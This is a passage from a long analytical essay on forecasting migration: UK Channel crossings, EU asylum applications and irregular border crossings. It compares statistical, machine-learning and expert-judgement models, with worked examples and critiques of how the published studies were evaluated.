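Other forecasters have predicted yearly totals. Migration Watch UK's *Channel Crossing Tracker* reports that the Home Office predicted at the start of 2023 that crossings could reach 85,000, apparently as an upper figure. GB News' *Illegal migrant crossings to smash record high* (2025) reports a worst-case forecast of 50,000 arrivals in 2025 by the data scientist Richard Wood, who fitted a model with weather and sea conditions to data from 2020 to 2024. IBTimes UK's *Small Boat Crisis* (2026) reports that, at the start of 2026, experts expected a further rise.

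The table also includes a simple calculation for 2025 that applies the growth in the first five months to the whole year. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from LBC (2026), and the latest count comes from CNA's *823 migrants arrive in UK on small boats in 2026 daily record* (2026).

| Year | Forecast | Predicted | Previous year's total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Home Office, upper figure | 85,000 | 45,774 | 29,437 |
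| 2025 | January–May growth continues | 52,000 | 36,816 | 41,472 |
| 2025 | Wood, worst case | 50,000 | 36,816 | 41,472 |
| 2026 | Experts, New Year | above 41,472 | 41,472 | 25,109 by 6 December |

Wood's worst-case figure was 21 per cent above the outcome, whereas a forecast that repeated the 2024 total would have been 11 per cent too low. But a worst case should normally be higher than the outcome, so this comparison is a weak test of his model. The Migration Observatory was more cautious, writing in mid-2025 that nobody could yet tell whether the spring increase would last.

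### The fall in 2026

In the year to September 2026, 26,581 people arrived (Herbert, *Nightmare for Reform as illegal immigration, small boat arrivals and asylum claims*, 2026). That was 42 per cent fewer than the 45,659 the Home Office counted a year earlier. Summer 2026 had the fewest arrivals of any summer since 2020 (Home Office, *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts*, 2026). But the busiest day of the year came in early December, when 823 people arrived in 13 boats (Euronews, *823 migrants cross from France to Britain in 13 boats*, 2026).

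The Home Office credits government measures for the decline, citing seizures of boats and engines and an April 2026 deal that makes payments to France depend on results. But the decline began before the deal. About 4,200 fewer people arrived in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024, based on the difference between the totals for the year to September 2025 and calendar 2025, which share the same first nine months. Seizures may have contributed before the deal, but they can also lead smugglers to put more people in each boat. According to LBC, the number of boats fell by 3 per cent in 2025 while the number of people rose by 13 per cent.

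The University of Oxford (2026) commented in August, when arrivals were 43 per cent lower than a year earlier, that it was impossible to say exactly why. The random-walk model can't determine the cause either, because a fall of 43 per cent is a change of −0.56 in the log intensity, about the size of one ordinary weekly shock in the example above. Even a policy that permanently halved crossings would be undetectable against the range of outcomes that the model allows over a year.

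The weekly French figures on prevented crossings, which the Home Office publishes alongside arrivals, would help more to explain a fall in arrivals. If preventions rose at the same time, policing would be a likely cause, whereas a fall in both would suggest that fewer people were trying to cross. But preventions, like US encounters, count attempts rather than people.

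## Asylum applications in the European Union: many indicators or recent counts alone

The Channel model used only past arrivals, but forecasters of asylum applications in the EU have more data. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes monthly counts for each member state from January 2008, and other data might give early warning of a change. By February 2026 the record covered 218 months, although only a few of them contain large shocks.

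Some researchers combine application counts with indicators that may change earlier, such as reports of fighting or internet searches for visas. Others forecast from the counts alone and focus on how large the next shock might be.

### What April 2020 and March 2022 did to the record

Zens and Bijak show in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) that applications fell across the EU at the same time in April 2020. Travel restrictions kept many people from reaching the countries where they would have applied. But an application is counted only when an official registers it. Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2022), in *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale*, point out that registrations dip every Christmas and Easter, when some asylum offices close, and recover soon afterwards. Offices in several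 countries also closed in spring 2020, so some of the missing applications were probably only delayed.

France received 175 asylum applications in its lowest month, but more than 4,100 in nine months out of ten. Greece received none in its lowest month. Zens and Bijak do not date these lows, but spring 2020 is the most likely time.

In March 2022 millions of people were fleeing Ukraine, but asylum applications did not rise to match. Most Ukrainians do not appear in the asylum figures because the EU activated its temporary protection scheme on 4 March. The scheme gives them residence and the right to work without an individual asylum decision, and Eurostat counts them separately. Poland, which borders Ukraine and took in a large share of the refugees, recorded no more than 3,010 asylum applications in any month up to February 2026.

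The definition of the asylum series therefore did not change, but the series left out most of the new people who needed housing. A planner who has to house both asylum applicants and Ukrainians under the scheme needs a second forecast. Some of those Ukrainians could also apply for asylum if the scheme ended, and forecasters can't measure that risk from past data.

### Early signals from news, searches and borders

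Carammia and colleagues built a system that forecasts weekly asylum applications up to four weeks ahead. It has a separate model for each pair of origin and destination countries, such as Syria and Germany, because the causes of migration differ between pairs. Two of the three researchers had worked at the EU's asylum agency, which receives provisional weekly counts from national authorities. These counts are not public, and in 2019 they were 6 per cent below the official total.

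| Early signal | Source | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Events in countries of origin and transit | GDELT news database | Daily |
| Internet searches on 17 topics, such as passports or Germany | Google Trends | Weekly |
| Irregular crossings detected at the EU's border | Frontex | Monthly |
| Recognition rates, the share of asylum decisions that grant protection | National authorities | Monthly |

The team selected 240 types of event and weighted each by how likely it was to cause or prevent displacement. In the event list of the preprint of the same title (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2020), an occupation of territory adds 1 to the conflict index and a ceasefire subtracts 1/3. A week with ten occupations and three ceasefires would score 9.

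The system first looks for series that have changed recently. One of its rules compares a series' average over the last 6 weeks with its average over the last 24 and raises a signal if the first is more than 1.1 times the second. The system also estimates how many weeks changes in each series usually precede changes in applications.

The next step fits an elastic net, a regression that selects its own variables, to the previous 12 months of data. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

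(1/N) Σ (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j x_ij)² + λ (¼ Σ β_j² + ½ Σ |β_j|)

The first part is the average squared error. The second penalises large coefficients, more strongly as λ increases. The absolute values shrink weak coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those variables. The squares spread the effect across correlated variables instead of arbitrarily keeping only one. The window then moves forward a week and the selection starts again.

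This procedure has to guard against chance findings because twelve months contain only 52 weekly observations, while the system can consider hundreds of variables. A forecaster who tested 300 unrelated series one at a time at the 5 per cent level would find about 15 that appeared to matter. The penalty removes many of these, but not necessarily all.

For Syrians in Germany, the best predictors up to mid-2018 included the Greek recognition rate and searches in Syria about Egypt. Later they included searches about passports and events in Turkey. Carammia and colleagues interpret this as a real change in how people migrate, and note that variables tend to stay in the model for several weeks. That persistence is weak evidence of such a change, because successive windows share 51 of their 52 weeks, so a variable selected by chance would also tend to stay.

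The system also forecasts any predictor whose future value it needs, using a vector autoregression fitted to the last 12 weeks. With one lag and ten predictors, each equation has 11 coefficients and only 11 usable observations, so it can fit the past perfectly even if it has no predictive value. If the estimation fails, the system uses an ARIMA model for each predictor, and if that also fails, a plain average.

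### How the system did, and what 2020 would have done to it

Carammia and colleagues simulated weekly forecasts from April 2017 to September 2019. For Syrians in Germany, their system's average error was 7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for an ARIMA model that used only past applications. In the preprint, they rated the system's forecasts as very good for 30 of the 43 pairs of countries with enough applications to judge, and poor or very poor for nine. The ARIMA model was better for only four pairs.

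These ratings are probably too generous. The preprint's table gives an "absolute" error of −6 people for Iraqis in Germany. An absolute error can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions must have partly cancelled. Forecasts that were 40 per cent too high one month and 40 per cent too low the next would average to zero and be rated very good. The ratings therefore show that the system had little bias on most routes, but its typical error could still have been large.

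Researchers also dispute the choice of test period. In *Forecasting Bilateral Refugee Flows with High-dimensional Data and Machine Learning Techniques*, Boss, Groeger and colleagues (2023) object that it left out the surge of 2015–16 and that many flows were steady during it. Carammia and colleagues call the period a hard test because the training data included the fall in applications after the EU's March 2016 agreement with Turkey. Average monthly applications fell from 123,000 in the year to September 2016 to 63,000 in the following year. But by late 2017 a 12-month training window no longer contained that fall, so most of the test was easier than the preprint suggests.

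Neither version reports forecasts for 2020, but the event weights suggest that the system would have struggled that spring. A curfew or a state of emergency adds a full point to the political index because it may normally be a sign of repression that drives people out. In March 2020 governments imposed both to keep people at home. A model that had learned a positive link between the index and applications from the previous year would have forecast more applications just as they collapsed. It could have corrected the link as the window moved, but only after several weeks of large errors.

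### Detecting a change without forecasting its size

Napierała, Hilton and colleagues (2022) took on an easier task in *Toward an Early Warning System for Monitoring Asylum-Related Migration Flows in Europe*. They borrowed methods that factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. According to Boss and colleagues, the early warning system monitors weekly and monthly asylum applications and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold.

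A common rule of this kind adds up the excess over the usual level:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + y_t − k)

Here y_t is the number of applications and k is the usual level plus a tolerance. Suppose the usual level is 1,000 a month, the tolerance is 100, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 500. Counts of 1,050, 1,250, 1,300 and 1,350 give sums of 0, 150, 350 and 600, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month. No month was more than 35 per cent above the usual level, but the accumulated excess was hard to explain as noise.

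A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The rule doesn't forecast how many people will apply, so it can help an agency decide when to activate a contingency plan but not how many beds to rent.

### Testing indicators against the latest count

*Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques* (Boss, Groeger and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods of forecasting monthly asylum applications from 157 countries of origin. It reports that the best method beat a random walk at horizons of 3 to 12 months. The 2023 working paper, which covered 150 countries of origin and data up to April 2021, gives the details.

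The team combined hundreds of economic, conflict and disaster indicators with about 200 series from Google Trends. They trained each model on 50 months of data. Their best forecast was the average of the forecasts from two methods, a random forest and gradient boosting. Both methods combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups by their indicator values and bases its forecast on what happened in each group.

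The table shows the root mean square error of this combination divided by that of the random walk, which repeats the latest count. A figure below 1 means the indicators helped.

| Routes | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 1.30 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50 largest | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On the largest routes, the indicators made one-month forecasts much worse and improved longer ones by 5 per cent at most. This version of the model also included past applications, so a lack of recent counts does not explain the poor short-term result. Part of the reason may be that a random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't forecast 8,000 applications if the highest figure in its training data is 4,000. A random walk catches up with a surge a month later. The indicators helped more on small routes, where flows were steadier.

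The elastic net, the method that Carammia and colleagues used, failed badly when Boss and colleagues ran it automatically on thousands of routes, with practically infinite errors on some of them. Boss and colleagues used a version for counts, which typically makes forecasts grow exponentially with the predictors, so an unusual value can produce an absurd result. The weekly system would therefore not necessarily fail in the same way, but the finding shows that someone has to check such forecasts before an office uses them.

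The pandemic caused large errors too. The combined model clearly overpredicted applications by Pakistanis in Italy in early 2020. Another combination, based only on Google searches, kept forecasting Venezuelan applications in Spain after they had dropped to zero, and continued to overpredict afterwards.

### When search behaviour changes

Google Trends gives a term's share of all searches in a country, rather than the number of searches, and scales it so that the highest month equals 100. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 searches are about visas. If a lockdown raises total searches to 125,000 and people still make 500 visa searches, the index falls by 20 per cent, although interest in visas hasn't changed. People may also search for "travel" because they want a refund.

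Many of the series contain little information even in normal times. Boss and colleagues combined each of their 192 search terms with the name of each EU country, as in "visa Germany". Google reports zero when a term has too few searches, and even the visa combinations were above zero in only 6 per cent of observations. Search data improved the forecasts only slightly when the model already included the other indicators.

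For the 20 largest routes, though, a model that used only search data beat the random walk at 6 and 12 months. That could be useful where other data arrive late. But researchers have tested search data less thoroughly than mobile phone records or satellite images, according to a review for the European Commission, *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (Bosco, Grubanov-Boskovic and colleagues, 2022).

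An indicator can also have a clear statistical link with past applications but be of little use in forecasting. *Climatic conditions are weak predictors of asylum migration* found a significant link between temperature and past applications. Because such a link may reflect overfitting, the paper then trained models on four-year windows, tested them on the following year, and found that climatic conditions were weak predictors of asylum migration.

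### Shocks common to the EU and shocks to one country

Zens and Bijak use no indicators. As in their Channel model, applications follow a Poisson distribution whose log intensity z is a random walk. What is new is that they model 27 countries together and split each month's change into two parts:

z_it − z_i,t−1 = u_it + λ_i1 v_1t + … + λ_iQ v_Qt

Here u_it is a shock particular to country i, such as a change in its asylum law. Each v is a shock common to several countries, such as a war or a pandemic, and the loading λ measures how strongly the country's applications respond to it. A common shock of −1 would cut expected applications by 39 per cent in a country with a loading of 0.5 and by 10 per cent in one with a loading of 0.1. The same shock would raise them by 11 per cent in a country with a loading of −0.1.

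Negative loadings can represent people moving from one destination to another. Guichard and Machado (2025), in *The externalities of immigration policies on migration flows*, estimate that when a destination adds a country to its list of safe countries, applications there from that country fall by 29 per cent, and some people go elsewhere instead. Zens and Bijak use only each destination's total, so such effects are hard to see in their data. For example, if the listed country had supplied a fifth of a destination's applications, the total would fall by about 6 per cent.

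Both kinds of shock can have stochastic volatility, which lets the correlation between countries change over time. Suppose two countries each have a loading of 0.1 on one common shock, and their own shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the common shock has a standard deviation of 1, their monthly changes have a correlation of 0.5. If a crisis raises the common shock's standard deviation to 3, the correlation rises to 0.9.

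The correlation between countries' applications matters for an EU emergency fund. If applications in two countries were independent, both would exceed their 90th percentiles in the same month about 1 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 3 per cent, and with 0.9 it is 7 per cent. But the model doesn't predict whether the next shared shock will raise or lower applications, so its central forecast for each country stays close to the latest count.

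### The test on 27 countries

Zens and Bijak trained each model on 113 months of data, forecast up to six months ahead, and then moved the window forward by one month. Repeating this gave 100 forecasts per country at each horizon, and the one-month forecasts covered June 2017 to September 2025. The 57 models they compared differed in the distribution of the shocks and in the number of common shocks, which ranged from zero to six. The benchmark was a random walk for each country with normally distributed shocks of constant variance.

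The table shows how much each country's best model reduced the average loss of forecasts one month ahead. The loss is the CRPS for the whole distribution and the pinball loss at the 95th percentile.

| Country | Whole distribution | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| France | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Spain | 28.5% | 59.1% |
| Greece | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Italy | 10.2% | 38.9% |
| Germany | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Austria | 2.5% | 10.2% |
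| Finland | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Average of 27 countries | about 10% | about 25% |

These gains are for the model that scored best in each country, chosen from the same 100 forecasts that produced the scores. The benchmark was one of the 57 models, so no gain could be negative. If the models were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the best of 57 would still look about 7 per cent better than average by luck. The real models resemble one another, so the effect of luck here is probably smaller. Zens and Bijak could measure it by choosing each country's model on the first 50 forecasts and scoring it on the last 50.

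They cite which models scored best as evidence for treating countries jointly. The best model included a common shock for 26 of the 27 countries when they scored the whole distribution, and for all 27 at the 95th percentile. But 54 of the 57 candidates included one, so picking models at random would have given about the same result. The evidence for stochastic volatility in country shocks is stronger. Only a third of the candidates included it, but the best model did for 25 countries on the whole distribution and for 20 at the 95th percentile.

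The benchmark may also have been unusually weak after April 2020. Suppose applications usually change by about 15 per cent a month, then fall from 10,000 to 200 and return to 10,000 the next month. If both changes are in a 113-month window, a model that assumes normally distributed shocks with constant variance raises its estimate of their standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.54 on the log scale. Its 95th percentile for the following month rises from about 12,800 to 24,300. April 2020 stayed in the training data until the end of the test, so it could have affected 65 of the 100 one-month forecasts.

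This may explain why France gained so much. Zens and Bijak suggest that simple models understate or otherwise misrepresent the risk of a surge, but in this example the simple model greatly overstates it. The better models would then have kept planners from renting too many beds, which is useful but different from predicting a surge.

The benchmark's prior also widens its ranges in calm countries, because it acts like five extra months of data with typical shocks of about 0.77. With 113 months of data and a true typical shock of 0.15, it raises the estimate to about 0.22. The stochastic volatility models don't have this prior, so part of their advantage may come from its absence.

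### Ranges at longer horizons

The selected models were well calibrated one month ahead, at least on average. At longer horizons their ranges were too wide.

| Horizon | Outcomes below the 10th percentile | Below the 90th percentile | Inside the 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 90.4% | 80.4% |
| 3 months | 7.0% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| 6 months | 5.4% | 95.0% | 89.6% |

The averages hide differences between countries. One month ahead, the 80 per cent range contained only 68 per cent of outcomes in Austria but 91 per cent in Denmark.

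The likely cause is the random walk, whose ranges also widened too fast in the Channel example. With 1,000 applications now and a typical monthly shock of 0.2, the model's 90th percentile six months ahead is about 1,870. If the model's 80 per cent range actually contains 90 per cent of outcomes, the correct figure is closer to 1,630. A reception service that used the model's percentile would prepare for about 240 more applicants than it intended. For these horizons, Zens and Bijak suggest letting applications return towards a usual level or adding indicators.

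### Choosing between indicators and counts

None of these studies tests an indicator system against the model of Zens and Bijak on the same months.

| | Carammia and colleagues | Boss and colleagues | Zens and Bijak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Weekly, by nationality and destination | Monthly, by nationality and destination | Monthly, by destination |
| Data | Counts and four kinds of early signal | Hundreds of indicators and searches | Counts only |
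| Training window | 12 months | 50 months | 113 months |
| Horizon | 1–4 weeks | 1–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Test period | April 2017–September 2019 | 2012–April 2021 | June 2017–February 2026 |
| Benchmark | ARIMA | Latest count | Random walk with normal shocks |

Boss and colleagues come closest to settling whether indicators improve on recent counts, because they compare indicators with the latest count over the same months. The latest count was more accurate for one-month forecasts on large routes, while indicators were slightly more accurate from six months ahead. But the study scores only single-number forecasts, so indicators might still improve the upper percentiles of a forecast, for example by showing that a war has made a surge more likely.

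The count model's output is more useful for planning beds because it gives a full distribution for each country, from which an agency can choose the percentile that fits its costs. Zens and Bijak cite a Dutch rule, reported by the OECD, that the asylum reception budget must lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast. Under the pinball loss, choosing the 70th percentile implies that a missing bed costs 2.3 times as much as an empty one, and choosing the 30th implies the reverse. However, the count model doesn't forecast which nationalities will apply, which an agency has to know to arrange interpreters.

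A model that uses only counts is also easier to maintain, since it needs just one public series per country. But Eurostat usually publishes validated figures about two months late. In early December the latest month would be September, so a "one-month-ahead" forecast would be for October, which is already over. A forecast for January would be four months ahead, and the forecast ranges are too wide at that distance. The weekly counts shared within the EU would shorten the delay, and they may help a national office more than another hundred indicators.

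## Irregular crossings into the European Union: adding expert judgement

The asylum models were well calibrated one month ahead, but by six months their ranges were too wide. EU law nevertheless requires a forecast for the whole of the coming year. Under the Asylum and Migration Management Regulation, part of the migration pact the EU adopted in May 2024, the European Commission must issue a migration report by 15 October each year. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) quotes the requirement for "a projection for the coming year, including the number of anticipated arrivals by sea".

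The Commission uses the report to decide which member states are under "migratory pressure", and considers the projection when it proposes a solidarity pool for them. Other countries contribute by taking in asylum applicants, paying, or sending equipment and staff. Agence Europe's *Pact on Migration and Asylum* puts the yearly commitment at 30,000 relocations or €600 million, which is €20,000 per person. On 3 December 2026, ministers agreed on the contributions for 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026).

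### The forecast for 2026

The European Commission's *European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)* came out on 11 November 2025, about four weeks late. It projected fewer irregular arrivals on all the main routes in 2026 than in 2024, with the central Mediterranean still the busiest. The detailed projection is in a separate document that the Commission classified as restricted, so outsiders can check only the direction of the forecast, not its size.

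For the EU as a whole, the direction looks right. The second report, published on 6 November 2026, found that crossings fell by more than a third in the first half of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026).

But this forecast was easy to get right. The Commission had no full-year figure for 2025, so it compared 2026 with 2024, and crossings were already falling. EMN Luxembourg's *Asylum and Migration Overview 2025 and Statistical Annex* gives 180,211 crossings for 2025, 25 per cent fewer than in 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about 240,000. Crossings would have had to rise by a third in 2026 for the projection to be wrong. A forecast that repeated the 2025 figure would also have predicted a fall from 2024.

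A forecast can also get the total right but miss the event that matters most to policy. The report expected arrivals in Spain to stabilise or decline. Euronews' *Ceuta crisis drives EU towards tougher migration stance* (2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, a crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, was pushing the EU towards a tougher line on migration. The Commission then cited Ceuta as one of its reasons for listing Spain as under pressure.

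### How the judgement enters the model

The projection builds on work by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, where four of the five researchers behind the December 2025 paper are based. Their previous model used data alone and forecast six months ahead. They found few indicators that gave timely warning of a sudden change, so they added a variable that analysts can set by hand.

The data are monthly detections on five routes since January 2009. As on the US border, one person can account for several detections. The model gives each past month a class c, which depends on the number of detections x and on s, the standard deviation of detections in that calendar month over the years:

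c = 0 if x < s

c = 0.5 if s ≤ x < 2s

c = 1 if x ≥ 2s

Suppose s is 10,000 for August. This step, which doesn't involve analysts, then puts an August with 7,000 detections in class 0 ("stable"), one with 14,000 in class 0.5 ("moderately unstable"), and one with 26,000 in class 1 ("unstable").

A single surge can distort the classes. If a route had 3,000 detections in each of 14 Octobers and 200,000 in another, the standard deviation would be about 51,000, and an October with 40,000 detections, 13 times the usual number, would still count as stable. Something like this probably happened on the eastern Mediterranean route, where 89 per cent of months are in class 0 and the record includes the surge of 2015. Bosco and colleagues also tried the median absolute deviation, which resists outliers, but kept the standard deviation because it worked on all five routes.

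The forecasting model is a neural network, a set of equations whose weights a computer adjusts until the outputs match past data. Its inputs are the year, the calendar month and the class. The month is entered as a sine and a cosine, so that December and January have similar values.

A class for the coming year can't be calculated from detections, because there are none yet. Instead, analysts describe what they expect on each route, taking into account conflicts, economic conditions, smuggling and border controls, and the modellers translate their answers into a class. They can choose a value between the standard ones, or above 1 if they expect more crossings than ever before.

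Bosco and colleagues recommend intermediate values, such as 0.2, when analysts are unsure which class to choose. This treats a small chance of a very large number of crossings as if it were a moderate number. Suppose the model predicts 20,000 crossings for class 0, 60,000 for class 0.5 and 120,000 for class 1, and analysts see an 80 per cent chance of a calm year (class 0) and a 20 per cent chance of a surge (class 1). If predictions change linearly between classes, a class of 0.2 gives 36,000, which is unlikely in either case. Analysts would do better to run the model for classes 0 and 1 and weight the results by their probabilities. The 90th percentile would then fall among the surge outcomes, near 120,000.

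### What the forecast range includes

The team trains many networks from different random starting weights and uses a selection procedure to choose 100 of them. For each month, it discards the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of their outputs. It then builds 10,000 artificial years by drawing one of the remaining values for each month, adds up the 12 values in each year, and reports the smallest and largest totals as the range.

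This range shows how much the 100 networks' forecasts differ. It leaves out the risk that the analysts chose the wrong class, because all the networks receive the same one. It also leaves out the ordinary variation in crossings that would remain even with the right class.

Drawing each month separately narrows the range of yearly totals further, because high and low months partly cancel. Suppose the remaining outputs for each month have a standard deviation of 1,000. If a network that is high in one month is equally high in all of them, the networks' yearly totals have a standard deviation of 12,000. If each month is drawn separately, the standard deviation is only 1,000 × √12, or about 3,500.

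Taking the smallest and largest totals has the opposite effect, but the resulting range has no stated probability. A planner therefore can't tell whether its upper end represents the 90th percentile or the 99th. The range also depends on the number of artificial years. With 100 instead of 10,000, it would be about a third narrower, even though nothing about migration had changed.

### A test that used the outcomes

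Bosco and colleagues tested the method on 32 periods of 12 months, the first starting in February 2021 and the last ending in August 2024. They trained each model only on data from before the period it forecast. But they had no analysts' judgements for those years, so they calculated the "future" classes from the actual crossings.

They made these classes less precise to imitate human error. In the main test, the model received the average class for each half-year. In a second version, they rounded that average to 0, 0.5 or 1, and in a third, they used the exact class for every month. If the monthly classes in one half-year were 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the model would receive 0.58 in the main test and 0.5 in the rounded version.

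The table shows how many of the 32 outcomes fell inside the range. The last column is calculated from the published average errors.

| Route | Average class | Rounded class | Exact classes | Average distance outside the range when it missed (average class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 25 | 31 | 1,400 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 31 | 32 | 1,500 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 23 | 26 | 7,100 |
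| West African | 20 | 19 | 23 | 4,200 |
| Western Balkan | 19 | 10 | 18 | 12,200 |
| All routes, of 160 | 119 | 108 | 130 | |

The paper reports much smaller average errors, between 0.5 and 4 per cent. It measures error as the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, and counts it as zero when the outcome falls inside. A range from zero to ten million would therefore have zero error. The evaluation doesn't penalise wide ranges or compare the model with a simple benchmark such as the previous year's total.

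Using actual outcomes is a more serious problem. A month's class is a rough version of the number the model is supposed to predict. Bosco and colleagues describe the monthly counts as roughly exponential, a distribution with many low values and a few very high ones. For an exponential distribution, someone who knew nothing about migration could account for about 80 per cent of the variance by predicting the average of each month's class. Six-month averages reveal less, but they still show whether a surge is coming and in which half of the year.

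The published evaluation therefore doesn't separate the model's error from the analysts' error. The two add up as follows:

y − f(ĉ) = [y − f(c)] + [f(c) − f(ĉ)]

Here y is the outcome, f is the model's forecast for a given class, c is the class calculated from the outcome, and ĉ is the class the analysts chose. In the example above, suppose that 65,000 people cross and the right class is 0.5, but the analysts chose 0. The forecast is 45,000 too low, of which 5,000 is the model's error and 40,000 comes from choosing the wrong class. A test that calculates the class from the outcome would measure only the model's error of 5,000.

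Bosco and colleagues conclude from the rounded version that the model can handle moderate mistakes in the class. But rounding an average to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 changes it by at most 0.25, whereas analysts who expect calm before a surge are wrong by 1. Even this small change cut the number of correct ranges on the western Balkan route from 19 to 10.

The forecasts for that route remained poor even with the exact classes. Crossings there more than doubled in 2021, rose by another 136 per cent in 2022 and then fell. The highest class covers everything above two standard deviations, so it can't distinguish a large surge from a record one. The west African route had the same problem, because crossings since 2020 have been up to a hundred times higher than before. Raising its maximum class from 1 to 1.2 increased the number of correct ranges from 20 to 26, but the team chose that value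 after seeing how high crossings had risen.

The 32 periods also provide fewer than 32 independent tests, because neighbouring periods share 11 of their 12 months. All 32 come from 43 months of data, which is less than four separate years.

The real task is also harder because the data arrive late. In the test, each forecast starts in the month after the training data end. Frontex's figures usually arrive two to three months late, so a report due in mid-October would use data up to about July and would have to forecast up to December of the following year, 17 months later.

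A fair test requires classes that analysts chose before the year began. Each yearly report should produce five classes, one for each route, so five reports would give 25. The Commission could publish them alongside the forecast ranges once the year is over, when the classes are presumably less sensitive.

### Expert opinion as a prior

An older method uses experts' answers as the prior in a Bayesian model. In a 2010 paper, Bijak and Wiśniowski did this for immigration to several European countries.

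Suppose an expert thinks the long-run level of a flow is μ₀ and expresses doubt about it as a standard deviation s₀. The data consist of n yearly observations with average x̄, and the flow varies around its level with a standard deviation σ. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is

(n x̄ + k μ₀) / (n + k), with k = σ² / s₀²

Here k is the number of years of data that the expert's opinion is worth. In a simple example, the five observations are 20,000, 60,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 60,000, with an average of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. The expert expects a level of 70,000.

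| Expert's standard deviation | Opinion worth | Combined level | 80% range for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 53,000 | 26,000–80,000 |
| 40,000 | 3 months | 41,000 | 13,000–69,000 |
| No expert | nothing | 40,000 | 12,000–68,000 |

A confident expert's judgement changes the forecast a lot when there are only five observations, which is why the short British series were so sensitive to their priors. Its influence shrinks as data accumulate, and with 20 observations averaging 40,000, the same judgement would raise the combined level only to 45,000.

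The class in the Commission's method has no such safeguard. Past data don't pull an extreme choice back towards the usual level, and the analysts' doubt doesn't widen the range. However, analysts who expect a deal with a transit country to collapse next spring can account for it directly when they choose a class, which is harder to do with a prior about the long-run level. A model could have both advantages if analysts gave a probability for each class instead of choosing one.

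According to Bosco and colleagues' summary, Bijak and Wiśniowski found that migration was barely predictable and that long-range forecasts were useless. Expert knowledge mattered, but it had much less influence on the kind of process the model inferred, such as whether a series was stationary. This suggests using experts mainly for information the data can't contain, such as a planned change in the law.

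### How far to trust the experts

Individual experts had a mixed record in the British, Australian and Channel cases. Their forecasts came to public attention for different reasons, so they don't show how accurate experts are on average.

A Delphi survey collects judgements more systematically. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Acostamadiedo and colleagues used one in 2020 to study immigration to the EU up to 2030. Neither the survey's long-range forecasts nor the ONS panel's forecast of British net migration in 2030 can be fully scored until the figures for that year exist.

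Until then, agreement among experts is tempting as a substitute for accuracy, but it is a poor one. If each of n experts has a typical error σ, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 20 experts are each typically wrong by 30 per cent and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 7 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 22 per cent, and adding more experts cannot bring this below 21 per cent. Showing experts each other's answers can make them agree more without making them more accurate.

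This matters for the EU's projection because its analysts are likely to make similar mistakes, since they draw on the same EU bodies, including Frontex, the asylum agency and the diplomatic service. Bosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysts' input mainly concerns past and present developments, so it may miss a future political shock. The Commission credits much of the expected decline to the EU's own border measures and its deals with other countries, which may make its staff slower to predict that those policies will fail.

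## Flows between all pairs of countries: learning from other routes

When a migration record is short, records from other routes can count as a few extra years of data, just as an expert's opinion can. A route here is a pair of countries in one direction, such as Poland to Germany. The 200 most populous countries form 39,800 routes, and the usual worldwide estimates give six values for each.

### How much to borrow

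Pooling moves the forecast for a route part of the way from the route's own average to the average of all routes:

forecast = w ȳ + (1 − w) m, with w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here ȳ is the route's average over n observations and m is the average of all routes. The variance σ² measures how much a route varies from one period to the next, and τ² measures how much routes differ in their usual level. With six observations and σ²/τ² = 6, w is 0.5, so the forecast lies halfway between the two averages. With one observation, w would be 0.14, and with 24 it would be 0.8. (The formula for an expert's prior is the same, with the expert's guess in place of m.)

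Pooling helps most routes but harms some. If the routes' usual levels follow a normal distribution, pooling halves the average squared error in the six-observation example. But it increases the expected squared error for the roughly one route in 12 whose usual level is more than 1.7τ from the average.

Routes around the world differ too much for the overall average to help much. Suppose that, on a log scale, the flow on a route typically changes by 0.5 between periods, while the usual levels of different routes have a standard deviation of 3, a factor of 20. Then σ²/τ² is 0.03, and the estimate for a route with six observations puts more than 99 per cent of the weight on that route's own data. A forecaster has to pool routes that are more alike, or pool something other than their levels.

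### A model of departures and destinations

In *Probabilistic forecasts of international bilateral migration flows*, Welch and Raftery (2022) pool information across routes, mainly about how flows change over time. They use estimated flows for six five-year periods from 1990 to 2020. Few countries publish flows, and their figures can conflict. In 2005, Germany recorded 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland recorded 12,300 departures to Germany (Gaskin and Abel, 2026, *Deep learning four decades of human migration*). The five-year estimates are instead based on changes in the number of migrants living in each country, so they leave out anyone who moves away and returns within the same period.

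The model first forecasts δ_it, the rate at which people leave country i in period t:

ln δ_it = (1 − φ) μ_i + φ ln δ_i,t−1 + ε_it

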